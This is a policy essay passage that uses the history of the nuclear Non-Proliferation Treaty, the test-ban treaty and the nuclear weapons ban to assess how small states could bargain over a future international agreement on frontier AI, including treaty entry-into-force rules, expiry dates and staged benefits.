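Ireland, a small state, did much to start the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the usual model for benefit-sharing. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously passed an Irish resolution calling for an agreement. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty. The historian Jonathan Hunt argues in *The Nuclear Club* (2022) that they and Britain supported it mainly because the spread of nuclear weapons threatened their pre-eminence.

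In the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV gave them a recognised right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI committed every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

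The countries without nuclear weapons failed to get a timetable, though Sweden, now a forum member, got the words "at an early date" added to Article VI. Several had wanted the nuclear powers to commit to specific steps, such as ending all tests, but the treaty does not require this. It also does not guarantee that the nuclear powers will defend the other parties or refrain from attacking them, and it has no clause that sends disputes to a court.

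In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Without a court clause to rely on, it could proceed only against Britain, India and Pakistan, which had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 without deciding whether the countries had broken their obligations. A small state that wanted to enforce a promise of AI access would need a clause in the treaty itself giving the court jurisdiction.

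The nuclear powers have partly kept the promise on peaceful technology. The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and water management. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries began coordinating stricter controls on nuclear exports, which many developing countries saw as a retreat from Article IV. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from one of their main restrictions, although India had never joined the treaty.

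Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of "peaceful" nuclear explosions cheaply, for jobs such as digging canals. Hardly anyone wants this now, so the promise has become worthless. Guaranteed access to a particular AI model could lose its value much faster, so small states would do better to ask for access to whatever models developers are selling at the time.

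The record on disarmament is worse. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but the United States and Russia made most of that reduction through their own decisions and agreements with each other. The last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

Parties to the NPT meet every five years or so to review it, which gives small states a regular chance to complain. The 2026 conference brought together diplomats from 130 countries for four weeks and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. An important reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was a quarrel between the United States and Iran over one sentence about Iran. The conference was the third in a row to fail, which its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called "disastrous for this regime". Goodman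 (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue. The other parties therefore lost whatever they had negotiated on disarmament because of disputes that most of them had no part in. Six months later, the parties still disagreed about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

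Small states had their best opportunity to bargain over the NPT in 1995, when its first 25-year term ended and a majority of parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent and needed votes. In exchange, the other parties obtained a promise to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996 and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments completed the test-ban treaty on time, but the Middle East zone still does not exist. The parties also gave up the chance to bargain over renewal again when they made the NPT permanent.

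### The test ban and its 44 signatures

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear test explosions. It will take effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) ranks this rule among the treaty's most important. The drafters chose states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, because they were the most likely to be able to build a bomb.

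Comparing the two lists in UNODA's *History of the Treaty* with the forum's membership shows that only eight of the 44 states given a veto are forum members: Austria, Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and Switzerland. All eight have ratified. The nine countries still holding up the treaty are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

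The other 100 forum members could not delay the treaty or bring it into force. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, which completed the treaty's coverage of the Pacific, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Tonga's ambassador called the ratification "a statement of who we are", but it did not change when the treaty would enter into force.

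A veto can also keep states from getting a rule they want. India objected to the 44-state requirement and to the lack of a deadline for disarmament, and it blocked agreement at the Geneva conference that had negotiated the text. Australia took an identical draft to the General Assembly, where a large majority adopted it over India's objections, but the Assembly could not make India ratify it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as the Arms Control Association notes.

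Even so, the CTBT has done some good. Since 1998 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test. The organisation preparing for the treaty runs a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions, including some in small states such as Fiji and Palau. But the restraint will last only as long as the powers choose to maintain it. The United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

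### A ban without the nuclear powers

Countries without nuclear weapons, including small states, had the most control over the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Costa Rica's ambassador presided over the talks, and Austria and Ireland were among the leading sponsors. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore, which convenes the Forum of Small States, was the only country to abstain.

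The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to take effect, and Honduras, another forum member, was the fiftieth to ratify. It took effect in January 2021 and had 75 parties and 25 further signatories by September 2026, according to Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026). The ban binds only its parties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Unlike the parties to the NPT that May, its members agreed on a text. They called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urged other countries to join, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing but put off creating a trust fund, Arete News reported in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).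 Agreement was easier partly because the governments with the most to lose were absent. Some of the countries best able to pay for victim aid were also absent.

Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban expect it to work slowly, by making the weapons less acceptable to the public and to investors. A similar treaty on frontier AI might eventually affect public opinion or persuade pension funds to avoid certain companies, but it would do little about a model planned for release next year.

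### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The comparison with AI is useful in some respects. In both cases a few countries have the technology, other countries want access to its peaceful uses, and an accident or attack could harm everyone. Governments can also try to control AI through a scarce physical input, advanced chips. These come from a few factories, and large clusters of them use a lot of power, so inspectors could count chips somewhat as they account for enriched uranium.

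Sweden ran a serious nuclear weapons programme until the late 1960s, and Switzerland studied building a bomb, so both gave up a real option when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar promise not to build frontier AI would be worth much less from most forum members today.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power station on uranium that it could not use in a bomb without further enrichment, but the same AI model might help a hospital design a drug and a criminal design a poison. A developer could build in safeguards, but the powers would still have a stronger argument for limiting access than they had with reactors. A stolen model, unlike stolen uranium, can also be copied at almost no cost.

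The role of private companies is an even bigger difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments own nuclear weapons and can bargain over them directly, but companies own most frontier AI models and decide where to sell them. A government that promises access to AI must therefore be able to make its companies provide it. The 1968 bargain rested on governments' promises about equipment and information, much of which they controlled through export licences. An AI agreement would need a firmer commitment, such as requiring developers to offer approved models to every member country on similar terms.

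Small states acting alone have little power over the AI companies. A developer wants good relations with governments that host its data centres or might become large customers, but it could lose most small markets without much harm. In 2024 Meta declined to release some of its newest models in the European Union because of uncertainty about EU rules. If a company will withhold products from a market of about 450 million people, a threat from Fiji or Suriname to ban them is unlikely to change its behaviour. The 17 forum members in the EU are better placed, because the EU can fine a company and its market is costly to abandon for long. Small states outside the EU might gain influence by buying AI services together. As a group, they could insist on support for local languages, incident warnings and a notice period before the company withdrew.

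Companies can also make separate offers to individual governments. A government with free access to a good model for its schools may see less reason to hold out for a treaty. Balakrishnan's proposal to bring companies into a compact would at least put these promises in a single agreement, but the compact would need penalties for breaking them.

### Treaty designs that would help

The rule for bringing an agreement into force decides whose refusal matters. The table sets out the main options, including one from shipping.

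| Rule | Example | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| The powers agree between themselves | US–China AI dialogue | No small state |
| Named powers plus a few dozen others | NPT: the US, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus any 40 | The named powers; the others are easy to replace |
| Every state on a list | CTBT: 44 states | Each listed state, including eight forum members |
| Any fixed number of states | Nuclear ban treaty: 50 | Small states, but only over a treaty the powers can ignore |
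| States with a share of the activity | Ballast water convention: 30 states with 35 per cent of merchant shipping tonnage | States where the activity is registered or located |

The shipping rule has worked well for some small states because many of the world's ships sail under their flags. Forum members Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama have the three largest registers. Finland, another member, brought the ballast water convention over its threshold in 2016. A similar rule for AI would probably count computing power, which would give the United States and China most of the influence. It might make the UAE's signature valuable, but it would give Fiji and Burundi no influence.

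Requiring a high number of ratifications would help more of the forum's members. Only 85 UN members are outside the forum, so a treaty that needed 120 ratifications, including those of the United States and China, could not take effect without at least 35 forum members. Seventy-four forum members could block it by refusing together, which would give them a reason to negotiate jointly and the powers a reason to listen. A high threshold would also be risky. The powers could sign a bilateral deal instead, and if the danger from frontier AI is serious, small states would suffer from the delay too.

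For this reason, a threshold of around 40 or 50 may be more realistic, combined with an expiry date, which would best preserve small states' bargaining power after the treaty starts. If the agreement lapsed after five years unless a majority of its members renewed it, the powers would have to show by then that they had provided the promised access and warnings. The NPT's parties had this power once and gave it up, so small states should insist on repeated renewals. Five years is a long time in AI, but a shorter term might leave no time to set up inspections.

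Delivering the treaty's benefits in stages would also help small states. A state could register its computing clusters and admit inspectors only after it had received the training, equipment or model access that the treaty promised. This would give more leverage to states with clusters worth inspecting. The others would need rights that did not depend on having something to withhold, above all the right to be warned of any serious incident that affected them and to bring complaints to a court or arbitrator.

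The powers would choose most of these rules, and they would have little reason to choose generous ones unless they wanted many countries to help with enforcement. They would need that help for a ban on large training runs that relied on tracking chips everywhere. Washington and Beijing could more easily agree to audit a few American and Chinese companies, which would not require other countries' help and would leave small states with almost nothing to bargain with.
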